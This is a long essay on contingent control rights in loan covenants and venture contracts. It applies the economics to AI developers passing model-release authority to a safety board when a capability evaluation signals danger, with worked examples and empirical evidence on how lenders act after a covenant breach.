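# Contingent Control Rights: Passing Decision Authority to Another Party When a Measurable Condition Is Met

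## What it means for control to pass on a signal

A contingent control right is a right to make certain decisions that passes from one party to another when an agreed condition is met. Bank loans and venture capital contracts have contained such clauses for decades, and economists have a theory of when they work better than leaving control with one party. The idea is also relevant to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Many of them have promised to add safeguards when a model shows a dangerous ability, but these promises leave open who judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

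Suppose a manufacturer's bank loan requires it to keep its current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts) above 1.5, and after a bad quarter the ratio falls to 1.4. The company has paid all its interest and is nowhere near bankruptcy, but the breach gives the bank the right to demand immediate repayment of the whole loan. Bankers call such a requirement a maintenance covenant because the borrower must satisfy it at every test date. The bank will probably not call in the loan. Chava and Roberts note in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (2008) that breaches rarely end that way. Instead, the bank uses the threat of calling in the loan to bargain, and can ask for a higher interest rate, a shorter loan or a say in what the company invests in. Roberts and Sufi found in *Control Rights and Capital Structure* (2009) that borrowers rarely switch lenders afterwards, even though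 their terms have got worse.

Suppose a founder sells shares to venture capital investors, who fund young companies in return for part ownership. The contract lets the investors demand after five years that the company buy back their shares, and it gives them a majority of the board if the company cannot pay. If that happens, the founder loses control of the board, and it can dismiss her. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied the contracts behind 213 venture investments in 119 companies and found terms that shift board rights after a missed dividend or buy-back payment in 19.2% of them. Only 0.5% had terms that shift board rights after a missed financial target, such as a profit figure. Shareholder voting rights depend on such targets more often. In one contract, the investors gained voting control if operating profit fell below an agreed amount.

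A hypothetical AI developer's charter lets the chief executive approve the release of each new model, unless a test indicates that the model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. In that case, authority over the release passes to a safety board. The chief executive still hires, sets budgets and runs the company, but only the board can approve that model's release.

In each of these cases a measurable event changes who decides, but the parties gain different powers. The investors get board seats, which they can use for any decision a board takes. The safety board gets one decision. The bank gets a threat it can use to try to influence the manufacturer, but no right to run it. Writers on finance say of all such breaches that "control shifts to creditors", but a drafter who copies that shorthand into a clause will not know which powers have passed.

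### Control rights and rights to money

A control right is the right to make a decision that the contract does not settle in advance. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the economics prize to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, quotes Hart's account of ownership, in which the owner may use an asset in "any way not inconsistent with a prior contract, custom, or any law".

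Control rights are separate from cash-flow rights, which entitle the holder to a share of what the business earns or sells for. An ordinary share combines the two, since it carries both a vote and a dividend, but venture capital contracts allocate them separately. The investors whom Kaplan and Stromberg studied typically held about half of the claim on the company's value, but they had a majority of the board in only 25% of the financing rounds. In 61%, neither they nor the founders had a majority.

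So a safety board can in principle hold power over a release without owning any of the profits. But a bank watches its borrower because its own money is at risk, and a board with no money at risk needs some other reason to pay attention.

Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, distinguishes decisions, which can be handed to another party, from actions such as effort, which cannot. Only the manager can choose how hard to work, but either shareholders or creditors can choose whether to replace the manager. Approving an AI release is a decision, so a clause can transfer it. The clause still depends on the care that the developer's staff put into testing the model, which it cannot transfer.

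### Why contracts leave decisions open

Parties to a contract cannot write down the right action for every future circumstance, so they need to settle who will decide. Economists call such a contract incomplete. Hart imagines IBM and Microsoft writing an agreement in 1980. Ideally it would have covered what happens if the internet takes off or Microsoft comes to dominate operating systems, but the future was too unclear for anyone to draft those clauses. Similarly, a biotech firm looking for a cure for diabetes may find that new research favours a different approach. Its investors could not have specified that change of direction when they signed, but they could have specified who would choose it.

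This literature centers on the idea that people who cannot agree in advance on a decision can still agree on a process for making it.

The parties cannot foresee the future, and they also need a signal that they can still enforce when they are no longer on good terms. The signal must therefore be verifiable as well as observable. Information is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if a court or an agreed third party can check it. An investor who attends every meeting may know that the founder has stopped listening to customers, but a judge could not establish this. A contract can safely make a transfer of control depend on whether a payment arrived by 30 June, which a judge can establish, but not on what the investor knows, even though the investor's knowledge may be a better guide to how the company is doing.

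A numerical condition needs a clear definition to be verifiable. Chava and Roberts confined their study to covenants on net worth and the current ratio partly because those measures are standardised. Many loans instead limit debt relative to earnings, and "debt" can mean long-term debt, total debt, secured debt or several other things depending on the loan. A court can enforce such a covenant if the contract defines "debt", but without a definition each side will present its own figure.

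Some theorists doubt that the gap between observable and verifiable matters as much as this suggests. If both parties have seen something, a contract could require each to report it to a third party and set the payments so that neither gains by lying. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that such schemes could achieve the same results as a complete contract, which would make it much less important who holds control. Hart and John Moore replied that the schemes can fail in complex settings when the parties cannot bind themselves against renegotiation, meaning later changes to the terms by mutual consent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences judges the debate unsettled and adds that nobody observes such schemes in real contracts. Their absence from real contracts probably matters more to a drafter, because a mechanism no court has ever seen is a poor basis for a decision about a dangerous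 model.

The same gap exists in AI development. Engineers who work with a model every day may become convinced that it knows far too much virology. Their conviction is observable inside the company and worth taking seriously, but an outsider could not check it. A test score is at least the kind of signal an outsider could check, provided the parties have agreed on the test, the tester and the conditions.

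### Other ways to settle a future decision

The simplest alternative to contingent control is to give one side permanent control. A founder who always decides may keep a failing project alive because she enjoys running it. Economists call this enjoyment a private benefit because she cannot transfer it as money. An investor with permanent control may close a project even when it is worth more to the founder than closing it saves. Each is the right person to decide only in some circumstances, a trade-off that Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton modeled formally in 1992. Permanent outside control would have a similar defect in AI, since a safety board that had to approve every release would spend most of its time on harmless ones.

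A fixed rule takes the decision away from everybody. Incurrence covenants, which appear in some risky corporate debt, work this way. When the borrower crosses the threshold, the covenant bars listed actions, but the owners stay in charge of everything else. Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli (2023), in *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects*, found that investment falls suddenly and significantly when borrowers trigger these covenants. Rules therefore have force even when nobody takes over, which is a point in their favour. They also remove the need to trust the party that would otherwise gain control.

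The objection to automatic rules is that they treat good and bad projects alike. *Sophisticated Borrowing Constraints and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (Ebsim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts hard borrowing limits, which force indiscriminate cuts when a shock tightens them, with covenant thresholds that bring creditors into the firm's decisions. A person can look at the particular case, though they can get it wrong. If the parties already know the right response, they should specify it in advance. If they only know that the present decision-maker will be badly placed to find it, they have a reason to pass control to someone else.

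AI developers have mostly written commitments that resemble rules. In a frontier AI safety framework, a developer describes how it will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds any. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own. The tests are called capability evaluations, and the capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that triggers a response under the framework.

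The tests measure a model's ability to help with a weapon only indirectly. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and some basic equipment and see whether they could produce and release a weapon, but nobody can run it. Testers can substitute laboratory tasks with a harmless organism. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that they more often set questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to be much help with a weapon, provided the testers have tried hard to draw out its best performance. A model that does well may or may not be dangerous. A developer can therefore leave a buffer by responding when the tests suggest that the ability is near, without waiting for proof that the model has it.

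The commitments take an if-then form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the developer delays release until the mitigations are in place. In the Carnegie Endowment's example, the dangerous capability is giving expert advice on weapons. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it.

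An if-then commitment is a promise about what will happen, whereas a contingent control right settles who will decide. The commitment has some advantages over a transfer of control. People who think the danger is imminent and people who think it will never come can both sign it, since the sceptics expect to pay for little more than the testing. Staff can also plan for it years ahead. But somebody still has to judge whether the model has the ability, and whether a determined person would "reliably" fail. The authority to make those judgments is a control right, and it stays with the developer's leadership unless the document assigns it elsewhere.

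The two fit together well enough. A developer could promise the safeguards and also name an outside body to judge whether they suffice. Something of the kind already exists in NVIDIA's framework, which at its highest risk score requires approval from an independent committee where the score below requires a business unit leader's. For the hypothetical developer with the biological weapons test, the pure forms would work out like this:

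| Arrangement | What the parties fix in advance | What happens when the model passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent control by leadership | Who decides, for good | The chief executive decides on release, as before |
| Fixed rule | The action | The developer does not release the model |
| If-then commitment | The safeguards | The developer holds the model back until leadership judges that the safeguards are in place |
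| Contingent control right | Who decides after the test | The safety board approves, limits or refuses release |

### What a drafter has to choose

Writing a contingent control clause involves seven choices that depend on each other. If the test is unreliable, for instance, it may be sensible to hand over the power to delay a release but not the power to cancel it.

1. Whether control should move at all. If the present holder would decide well in nearly every circumstance, a transfer adds cost and a new thing to fight about.

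2. Which right moves. For an AI developer this means choosing among several powers over a model: to approve its public release, to restrict who may use it, to stop staff using it internally. Together they make up deployment authority, and a clause can move one of them without the rest.

3. Which signal sets off the transfer. It has to be verifiable, and it has to track the thing the parties actually care about. These pull against each other, because the easiest facts to prove are often only loosely related to the danger.

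4. Where the threshold lies. Chava and Roberts give the illustration of a firm that must keep its net worth above $1 billion. At $1.05 billion it keeps control and at $0.95 billion the lender gains some, although the business is much the same. In AI there is also a question of proof. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, as Bengio and colleagues report, and "cannot rule out" will move control far earlier than "has shown".

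5. Who receives control. The recipient needs the competence to decide, a reason to take trouble over it, and enough independence from the party that has just lost the power.

6. What legal form the transfer takes. A bank can sue on its loan agreement. A company policy that the leadership may rewrite next week gives the safety board very little, whatever its wording.

7. How control returns. Lenders and borrowers can bargain their way back to normal terms, but the parties can also write the return into the contract. In 95% of the rounds that Kaplan and Stromberg examined, the investors' shares convert automatically into ordinary ones, and their special control rights lapse, if the company reaches the stock market on good enough terms. The median contract set the bar at three times the price the investors had paid.

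## When shifting control beats giving it to one side for good

Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, studied a deal between one person with an idea and another with money. They showed that one side can often hold control permanently without any loss. Making control depend on a signal does better only when each side would make the wrong decision in some circumstances and the project needs a lot of money relative to what it pays back.

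### The entrepreneur, the investor and the order of events

An entrepreneur with no wealth has a project that costs an amount K, which an investor must provide. Many investors compete to fund projects, so he can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and an investor will accept if she expects to get at least K back. Whatever the project is worth beyond K goes to him, so he wants the contract that makes the project most valuable in total, as long as it repays her.

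After they sign and she pays, both learn the state of the world, the circumstances that determine the best decision, such as how good the project has turned out to be. A court cannot verify the state, but it can verify a signal, such as short-run profits, that usually, though not always, matches it. The two may then renegotiate. Whoever holds control then chooses an action, such as continuing or liquidating the project, and the project pays out.

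Aghion and Bolton assume that the action is too complicated to describe at the start, so the parties can agree only on how to divide the money and who will choose the action. The parties can make both terms depend on the signal.

The investor and the entrepreneur each care about their share of the money, but the entrepreneur also cares about his private benefit. Hart's examples range from satisfaction in the work and a better reputation for the next deal to jobs for incompetent relatives and cash that the entrepreneur diverts to other firms he owns. The theory puts a money value on these benefits so that one can add them to the project's returns and work out which action is best overall.

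### An example

The following numbers are illustrations. The good and bad states are equally likely, and the project costs 82. It pays either 100 or nothing, as in Aghion and Bolton's model, so a money return of 80 means an 80% chance of success. (Think of liquidation as a sale that may fall through.)

| State | Action | Money | Private benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Continue | 80 | 50 | 130 |
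| Good | Liquidate | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Bad | Continue | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Bad | Liquidate | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The best plan is to continue in the good state and liquidate in the bad one. This plan is worth 110 on average, of which 85 is money, so the project can repay its cost. But the entrepreneur wants to continue in both states, and the investor wants to liquidate in both.

#### Entrepreneur control

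If the entrepreneur has control and the investor has a right to all the money, the entrepreneur continues in the good state and the investor gets 80. In the bad state he would also continue, for his private benefit of 40, and she would get 30. Liquidating would bring in 90, so he offers to liquidate if he can keep 60. She agrees, since she gets 30 either way. Renegotiation leads to the right decision, but he takes the whole gain. On average she gets (80 + 30)/2 = 55.

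Alternatively, the contract could promise him a share of the money large enough that he would liquidate in the bad state without renegotiation. Because the project pays 100 or nothing, the parties can only reward him for success. He will liquidate if his share t makes 90t at least 30t + 40, which requires a share of at least two thirds. That leaves her a third of 90, which is 30 again. Even if the contract pays him this share only on a bad signal, and the signal is always right, she can expect at most 55, so she will not put in 82.

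Entrepreneur control is therefore enough if the project is cheap. If this project had cost 55 or less, the entrepreneur could have kept control, and he and the investor would still have reached the right decision in both states. Hart describes an even easier case, in which the project earns back its cost whatever anyone decides, so the investor can hold safe debt. Entrepreneur control is also enough if the project can repay the investor and private benefits are comonotonic with total returns, meaning that the action with the highest private benefit is always the best action overall.

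#### Investor control

If the investor has control and receives all the money the project returns, she liquidates in both states and gets 90. She can then afford to fund the project and pay the entrepreneur an additional 8. But in the good state, she gains only 10 by liquidating, while he loses a private benefit of 50. He would be willing to pay her 10 to continue, but he has only 8, so she still liquidates.

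According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely will reach the efficient decision no matter who has the right to make it. Hart explains that this fails here because the entrepreneur has no money to pay the investor and cannot transfer his private benefit to her. She can pay him to give something up, so bargaining corrects his bad decisions more easily than hers. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, adds that an entrepreneur under investor control may benefit from building up cash for such payments.

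The contract could also give him a share of the returns to bargain with, say a ninth of the money in every case. In the good state, liquidating then gives her 80. He offers to give up his ninth if she continues, which also gives her 80, and she accepts. In the bad state she liquidates, he keeps his ninth, and she again gets 80. She makes the right decision in both states, but she expects to get back only 80 of the 82 she has to put in.

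So when the parties fix the split of the money in advance, investor control can raise 82 only if the investor always liquidates, which lowers the total value from 110 to 90. Investor control would have been enough if the project had cost 80 or less, because she could then have afforded to leave him the ninth. It is also enough whenever the action that earns the most money is the best one overall.

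#### Contingent control

Under contingent control, the entrepreneur keeps control after a good signal and the investor takes over after a bad one, with all the money going to her. If the signal is always right, he continues in the good state and she liquidates in the bad state. Nobody needs to renegotiate, since each of them has control only when they prefer the right action. The total value is 110, and she gets (80 + 90)/2 = 85. The entrepreneur has 28 left after repaying the cost, compared with 8 when she always liquidates.

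| Control | Good state | Bad state | Investor expects | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur | Continue | Liquidate after renegotiation | 55 | 110, but no investor will pay 82 |
| Investor, with all the money | Liquidate | Liquidate | 90 | 90 |
| Investor, with a fixed ninth for the entrepreneur | Continue after renegotiation | Liquidate | 80 | 110, but no investor will pay 82 |
| Contingent, on a perfect signal | Continue | Liquidate | 85 | 110 |

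When the cost is between 80 and 85, contingent control is better than the other arrangements. Below 80, one side can hold control permanently without loss. Between 85 and 90, the investor must have control and will always liquidate. Aghion and Bolton describe a pecking order in which a founder gives up more control the more outside money he needs. But the range in which a contingent clause is strictly better can be narrow, so a drafter can't assume that a given case falls inside it.

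Hart turns the result into a rough rule for placing the threshold. He ranks the events that a court could verify by how much value pursuing money alone would destroy in each. The investor should have control in the events where it would destroy the least, and only in as many of them as she needs to break even.

### When the signal is sometimes wrong

Let q be the probability that the signal matches the state. If it is wrong in the good state, the investor gets control and liquidates for 90. If it is wrong in the bad state, the entrepreneur keeps control and bargains her down to 30. Her expected return is

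½ [80q + 90(1 − q)] + ½ [90q + 30(1 − q)] = 60 + 25q.

This reaches 82 only if q is at least 0.88.

A false alarm earns the investor 10 but costs the project 40 in total. A missed bad state costs her 60 but costs the project nothing, because the entrepreneur still liquidates after renegotiation. The total value is therefore 90 + 20q, which falls slowly as the signal gets worse. At an accuracy of 0.88 it is 107.6. But a slightly worse test can make the clause unworkable. At 0.87 the investor refuses to sign, so the parties have to go back to a contract under which she always liquidates, and the total drops to 90.

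### Moving the money instead

Aghion and Bolton compared contingent control with an investor-control contract that split the money the same way for every signal. Vauhkonen (2002) pointed out in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* that the parties could make the split depend on the signal too.

In the example, the investor could have permanent control, with the entrepreneur getting a ninth of the money after a good signal and nothing after a bad one. If the signal is perfect, the entrepreneur gives up his ninth in the good state in return for the investor continuing the project, and the investor keeps all 90 in the bad state. The investor expects 85 and the total value is 110, the same as under contingent control.

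With an imperfect signal this contract is better for her. In a bad state with a good signal she still has control, so she liquidates, pays him his ninth and keeps 80, whereas contingent control would leave her with 30. Her expected return is

½ [80q + 90(1 − q)] + ½ [90q + 80(1 − q)] = 85,

whatever the accuracy of the signal. The total value is 90 + 20q, as before. So contingent control needs an accuracy of 0.88 to fund this project, and the alternative can fund it with any signal at all.

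Vauhkonen showed that contingent control beats this alternative only if an extra condition holds. It concerns what the investor receives when the state is bad and the signal is good:

money from continuing in the bad state > money from liquidating in the bad state × (money from continuing in the good state ÷ money from liquidating in the good state).

Here the left side is 30 and the right side is 90 × 80/90 = 80, so the condition fails by 50. It also fails, by 25, in the numerical example in Aghion and Bolton's article.

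Even with the comment's argument, permanent control with a fixed split fails for the reasons above, and where the condition holds, contingent control is still the best arrangement for some projects. The comment does show drafters that a contract can use a signal to shift money as well as control, and that shifting money is sometimes enough. This alternative works only because the entrepreneur can buy a decision from the investor. That is acceptable between a founder and his backer, but a safety board that let an AI developer buy its approval would be useless. The comment is therefore a weaker objection to contingent control over AI releases than to contingent control in finance.

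Control can also move in stages. Vauhkonen (2004), in *Essays on financial contracting*, added a middle state in which the two parties share control. Shared control usually does badly in these models because either side can block any decision, and the entrepreneur can threaten a standstill to take all the gains. Vauhkonen avoids this by having a coin toss settle any disagreement. A neutral board member whose vote neither side can predict would serve the same purpose.

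In his numerical example, a compromise in the middle state gives the investor 60 and the entrepreneur a private benefit of 50. If they disagree, each has an even chance of getting their favourite action. Disagreement is therefore worth 45 on average to each of them, so both prefer the compromise. Over all three states, the investor can expect about 73, compared with 33 if the entrepreneur always decides. A drafter who wants a stage of joint approval before a full transfer should therefore say what happens if the two sides cannot agree.

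### Effort, and why control moves on bad news

Aghion and Bolton's model allows control to pass to the investor after good news as well as bad. Hart imagines a start-up so successful that its founder is no longer the right person to run it. Investors would then get control so that they could replace him. Kaplan and Stromberg did not find this pattern in venture capital contracts. Hart suspected that this was because a founder will not work hard if success would lead to his replacement.

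Yerramilli (2011), in *Moral hazard, hold-up, and the optimal allocation of control rights*, models a manager whose effort nobody else can observe. That effort makes it more likely that the firm ends up in a good state, where continuing is worth more than liquidating. In the bad state, continuing is worth nothing. The contract can depend on a performance measure that matches the state with a probability between one half and one.

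Whoever has control can exploit the other side, a problem economists call hold-up. An investor can threaten to close a good firm unless she gets a larger share, and a manager can refuse to close a bad one unless he is paid.

Yerramilli finds that only two arrangements can be optimal. Either the investor always has control, or the manager keeps it after high performance and loses it after low performance. Leaving the manager in control after low performance is always worse, because it weakens the reward for effort. Contingent control protects the manager of a good firm from the investor's threats, but the manager of a bad firm may keep control if performance measures high by chance.

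A more accurate measure makes this less likely and so strengthens the case for contingent control. It is also stronger when the firm was more likely to succeed from the start and when the investor has more bargaining power.

Aghion and Bolton's basic idea therefore still holds in Yerramilli's model when the signal is noisy, and the model doesn't need to assume private benefits. That is an advantage, because Bolton concedes that the notion of private benefits is "somewhat vague". But if the signal is poor, the best arrangement in the model is permanent control by the investor, never by the manager. A developer who argues that capability tests are too unreliable to trigger a transfer of control could not use this model to argue that its leadership should keep control.

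How much a bad reading proves also depends on how common the bad state is. If a fraction p of cases are bad and the measure is right with probability β, then by the updating rule that Yerramilli uses, the chance that a case with a bad reading really is bad is

βp ÷ [βp + (1 − β)(1 − p)].

Suppose a measure is right 90% of the time for both good and bad cases. If half of all cases are bad, 90% of the transfers of control it triggers are warranted. If only one case in ten is bad, half of the transfers are false alarms.

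### Does the theory need contracts to be incomplete?

Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, argued that the usual explanation for incomplete contracts, that the parties cannot foresee what will happen, does not fit the models. In these models, the parties choose a contract by calculating their expected gains, so they must know the possible payoffs even if they cannot describe the events that would lead to them. People who know the payoffs can often design a contract that works without describing those events in advance.

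In one example, a research unit tries to invent something worth V to a customer. Nobody can describe the invention in advance, but the contract can require the unit to present a technique later and let the customer either buy it at an agreed price or refuse it and pay nothing. The contract can also bar the two from dealing with each other again. The customer will then accept a useful invention at any price up to V and refuse a useless one, so the parties do as well as if they had described the invention at the start.

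The arrangement depends on the parties keeping their promise not to renegotiate. If they can renegotiate and would split any gains equally, a customer facing a price above V/2 can refuse a good invention and then buy it for V/2, so the research unit can never secure more than half the value.

Tirole's argument weakens the usual justification for Aghion and Bolton's model more than it weakens their result. Vauhkonen notes that Aghion and Bolton had already proved that reporting schemes like those Maskin and Tirole later defended cannot achieve the best outcome in the model's setting. Tirole says he sympathises both with economists who build simple models of incomplete contracts and with those who worry about the foundations. Bolton admits that the limits on what a court will enforce came into the model "in a somewhat arbitrary fashion".

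The objection is weaker for AI, because a developer and a safety board do not know the payoffs. They could hardly agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, let alone how likely, so they could not write the kind of contract Tirole describes. But the people in Aghion and Bolton's model also calculate expected payoffs, so the model's exact cut-offs mean little for AI, even if the reasoning behind them is sound.

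### Applying the model to an AI developer

The developer's leadership takes the place of the entrepreneur. The action is to release a model or hold it back, the state is whether the model is dangerous, and the signal is the result of a capability evaluation.

The investor's counterpart is harder to identify. In Aghion and Bolton's model, the investor loses when the entrepreneur carries on with a bad project. With a dangerous AI model, the general public is in that position, and a safety board or outside body can at best act on its behalf. The developer's own shareholders fit the role poorly because they would profit from a release and bear little of the harm if a stranger used the AI model to build a weapon.

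The leadership's private benefits might include the prestige of being first, the pursuit of a mission, and influence over how the technology develops. From the public's point of view, the profits from a release are much like private benefits too, since the people at risk do not share in them.

The leadership may also sincerely believe that the model is safe. Bolton recalls that he and Aghion first built their theory on such disagreements, between an entrepreneur and a less optimistic backer, and switched to private benefits because almost everyone advised them to. In the earlier version, the entrepreneur tries to keep control where the two disagree most and gives it up where they disagree less. An AI developer with the same incentives would readily hand over decisions about models it also considers dangerous, but would resist handing over the disputed cases, which are the ones where a transfer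 would change the outcome.

The model's central idea carries over to AI, since the leadership and a board that cares only about safety would each decide badly in some cases. But several parts of the model have no counterpart there.

An entrepreneur gives up control because he would otherwise get no money. The public does not fund the developer's project, so it has no money to withhold. The developer therefore has no such reason to sign unless somebody with leverage insists, such as a government that can forbid the release, an insurer or a large customer.

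The people who would be harmed are also not parties to the contract, and they cannot renegotiate it. In the example, an entrepreneur who wrongly kept control in the bad state still liquidated, because the investor let him keep 60 in return. Millions of strangers cannot make a developer such an offer, so if a test fails to detect a dangerous model, the leadership releases it and no renegotiation corrects the mistake.

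An illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that each release is worth 50 to the developer, and that releasing a dangerous model does 5,000 worth of harm to other people. If the leadership ignores the harm, it releases everything, for an average result of 50 − 500 = −450. A board that thinks only about harm releases nothing, for a result of 0. If control passes to that board when a test of accuracy q indicates danger, the average result is

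0.9 × 50q − 0.1 × 4,950(1 − q) = 540q − 495.

Contingent control is then better than permanent board control only if the test is right at least about 92% of the time. If the harm were 500, any test better than a coin toss would be enough. The greater the possible harm, the stronger the case for permanent outside control, unless the test is very good.

Missing one more of every hundred dangerous models lowers the average result by 4.95, while one more false alarm in every hundred harmless models lowers it by 0.45. This difference is a reason to set a low threshold, even though the board would then receive many harmless models. The calculation assumes that the board blocks every model it receives. If it examined each one and released the harmless ones, a false alarm would only cause a delay. Some bias towards caution on the board may still be desirable, as Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole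 argued for investors.

Renegotiation can even make things worse. In finance it usually helps, because the people affected are the ones negotiating. But a developer and a safety board could agree to a release that suits them both and harms the public. And unlike the entrepreneur in the model, a large developer has plenty of money to offer. A drafter should therefore be more wary of letting the two sides waive an AI clause than of letting a bank waive a covenant.

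Finally, under a capability threshold, the developer's leadership usually loses control after a success. A model that reaches the threshold is likely to be among the developer's most valuable, so the leadership loses control just when it most wants to keep it. Hart's point about effort applies here, so the leadership may put less work into finding out what its models can do.

The clause can reduce this problem by tying control to the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. The leadership would then keep control if an agreed outside tester found that the safeguards worked, and lose it if they failed. This is closer to the arrangement Yerramilli recommends because it rewards the leadership for making a capable model safe.

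## What lenders do when a covenant gives them control

Most of the evidence on how people use control they gain through a trigger comes from company loans. Breaches are common, and public companies in the United States must disclose the ones they have not resolved. Roberts and Sufi searched the filings of 6,381 companies from 1996 to 2005 and found that more than a quarter had breached a financial covenant (a limit on an accounting measure). In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009) used a better search, included more small companies, and found that nearly 40% had a breach between 1997 and 2008.

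Few of these companies were close to collapse. At its first breach, the median company had positive cash flow and a stock market value above the book value of its assets. Among those with a credit rating, the median was BB, and about one in a hundred companies with that rating misses a payment within a year. Lenders therefore usually gain power while the company still has real choices to make.

### From breach to waiver

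On 30 September 2005, Digital Generation Systems breached its leverage covenant, which limits a company's debt. Borrowers typically report their leverage ratios to lenders every quarter and must tell them about a breach immediately.

Standard clauses give the lender these rights. In a 2000 contract between Digitas and Fleet National Bank, for example, a breach let the bank declare the whole debt payable immediately by written notice. The breach also ended the bank's duty to lend whatever Digitas had not yet drawn. Losing unused credit can hurt a company that relies on it to pay suppliers, even if the bank never demands early repayment.

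On 9 November, the lenders of Digital Generation Systems waived the breach, giving up their right to act on it. In return, they cut the company's credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million and raised its interest rate by one percentage point. They also halved the amount it could spend on equipment and buildings, checked that spending every quarter instead of every year, and tightened the limits on dividends. The company had strong cash flows the following year.

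The text of the company's quarterly report mentioned only the smaller credit line, and the other changes appeared in the attached loan agreement. Many companies disclose even less. Roberts and Sufi read the filings of 500 randomly chosen companies after a first breach, and 63% reported a waiver and no other action by the lender. Another 32% reported that lenders had taken action: 24% had their credit cut, 15% paid more interest and 7% had to pledge more assets as security. Companies do not have to publish the terms of a waiver, so 32% is a minimum, but this does not show that most waivers come with new terms.

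Nini and colleagues compared loans made within six months of a breach with earlier loans to the same borrowers. The new loans were smaller, shorter and more expensive, and they more often restricted dividends and investment. But where both loans limited a ratio such as debt to earnings, lenders loosened the limit to fit the borrower's weaker results. The comparison covers only borrowers who got a new loan, so it cannot show how lenders treated the rest.

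### How a threat reaches the chief executive

A breach gives a lender no board seats or votes. Lender liability laws also protect shareholders against creditors who interfere directly in management, so lenders have good reason to advise a borrower instead of giving it orders. Commercial lenders told Chava and Roberts that after a breach they sometimes "advise" managers to spend less and may ask for monthly or even weekly reports. When the restaurant company Chart House Enterprises breached two ratios in 2003, its lenders waived the breaches. The company, which still had the legal right to decide, announced that it had "elected to postpone" remodelling its restaurants until it had talked further with the lenders.

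Lenders can influence who runs the company in the same way. The law professors Douglas Baird and Robert Rasmussen describe how Krispy Kreme, the doughnut chain, replaced its chief executive with a turnaround specialist as a concession after a breach. Nini and colleagues studied chief executive turnover at companies in the S&P 1500, a share index of larger US firms. Boards forced out about 1.5% of chief executives per quarter in the year before a breach, 3% in the quarter of the breach and almost 4% in the next quarter.

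Poor results could explain some of these dismissals, but results had been getting worse for at least a year with no rise in dismissals before the jump around the time of the breach. After allowing for performance, the three economists estimate that a breach accounts for a nearly 4% chance of dismissal over the following year, twice the effect of a very large fall in cash flow. They also found a sharp rise in the hiring of turnaround firms. The evidence fits the Krispy Kreme case well, but it is circumstantial, because nobody recorded what the lenders said to the boards, and a breach might also have alerted directors to problems they had ignored.

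The threat works because borrowers have few other sources of credit. Only 4% of the companies in Roberts and Sufi's sample of filings ended their credit agreement within two quarters of a breach. Companies without a credit rating, which find it harder to raise money elsewhere, also cut their borrowing far more than those with one.

### Comparing companies on either side of the threshold

A company that breaches a covenant has usually had bad results, and it might have cut its spending anyway. Simply comparing companies in breach with other companies would therefore overstate the lenders' effect on spending.

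Chava and Roberts studied loans that US companies took out between 1994 and 2005. Their sample included 1,100 companies whose loans required a minimum net worth and 499 whose loans required a minimum current ratio. About a third of each group breached the requirement. Companies in the current ratio group invested 8.6% of their capital (property, plant and equipment) per quarter in the two years before a first breach and 5.1% in the year after it.

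To find out how much of this fall was due to the breach itself, they used a regression discontinuity design. A company's finances usually get worse gradually, but the lender gains its rights all at once, when the ratio drops below the threshold. If investment also drops suddenly at that point, the gradual decline in the company's finances is unlikely to be the reason. In simplified form, they estimated

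investment = b × breach + company effect + quarter effect + other measures + error,

where "breach" is 1 if the company was below its threshold in the previous quarter and 0 if it was not. The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the quarter effect removes changes in the wider economy. The other measures include cash flow, growth prospects and the distance from the threshold. The number b is then the change in investment that goes with the breach.

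When Chava and Roberts controlled only for company and quarter effects, they found that investment fell by 1.5% of capital per quarter. When they also controlled for the other measures, the fall was about 1%, which is 13% of what these companies normally invested. Chava and Roberts then kept only the quarters in which a company was within 20% of its threshold. This removed more than 60% of the data, but the estimates were still between 0.7% and 1%.

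The method would give the wrong answer if something else that affects investment also changed suddenly at the threshold. Managers who adjust their accounts to avoid a breach could cause this problem, but controlling for unusual accounting barely changed the result. Some managers cut investment beforehand to avoid a breach, which would make the estimate too low. The result also applies best to companies near the threshold, and a lender may behave quite differently towards one far below it.

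The effect varied widely between borrowers. Investment fell by 1.7% of capital per quarter when the company was new to its lender, and hardly changed when the two had dealt with each other at least three times before. It fell by 2.1% in companies with a lot of cash and 0.2% in those with little. Chava and Roberts conclude that lenders step in mainly where they have most reason to distrust the managers.

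They give a similar explanation for why investment fell by 2.3% at companies with one lender and by 0.3% at those with more than five. They think managers who owe money to many lenders have less to gain from misbehaving. But a single lender can also act faster, because it does not need anyone else's agreement.

Roberts and Sufi applied similar reasoning to borrowing. In the year before a breach, companies added debt worth 0.8% of their assets per quarter. Two quarters after it, they were repaying debt worth 0.25% of assets per quarter. The researchers did not know most of the companies' thresholds, so they controlled for the accounting measures that covenants commonly use, with more than 120 variables in the fullest version. Net borrowing still fell by about 0.5% of assets in the quarter after the breach. In a smaller set of loans with known thresholds, it fell by 0.6%.

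Companies that had breached a covenant but had fairly low debt borrowed less than heavily indebted companies that had not breached one. This is hard to explain without some influence from lenders, because if companies were only reducing excessive debt on their own, the heavily indebted ones should have borrowed less.

### Does lender control make companies more valuable?

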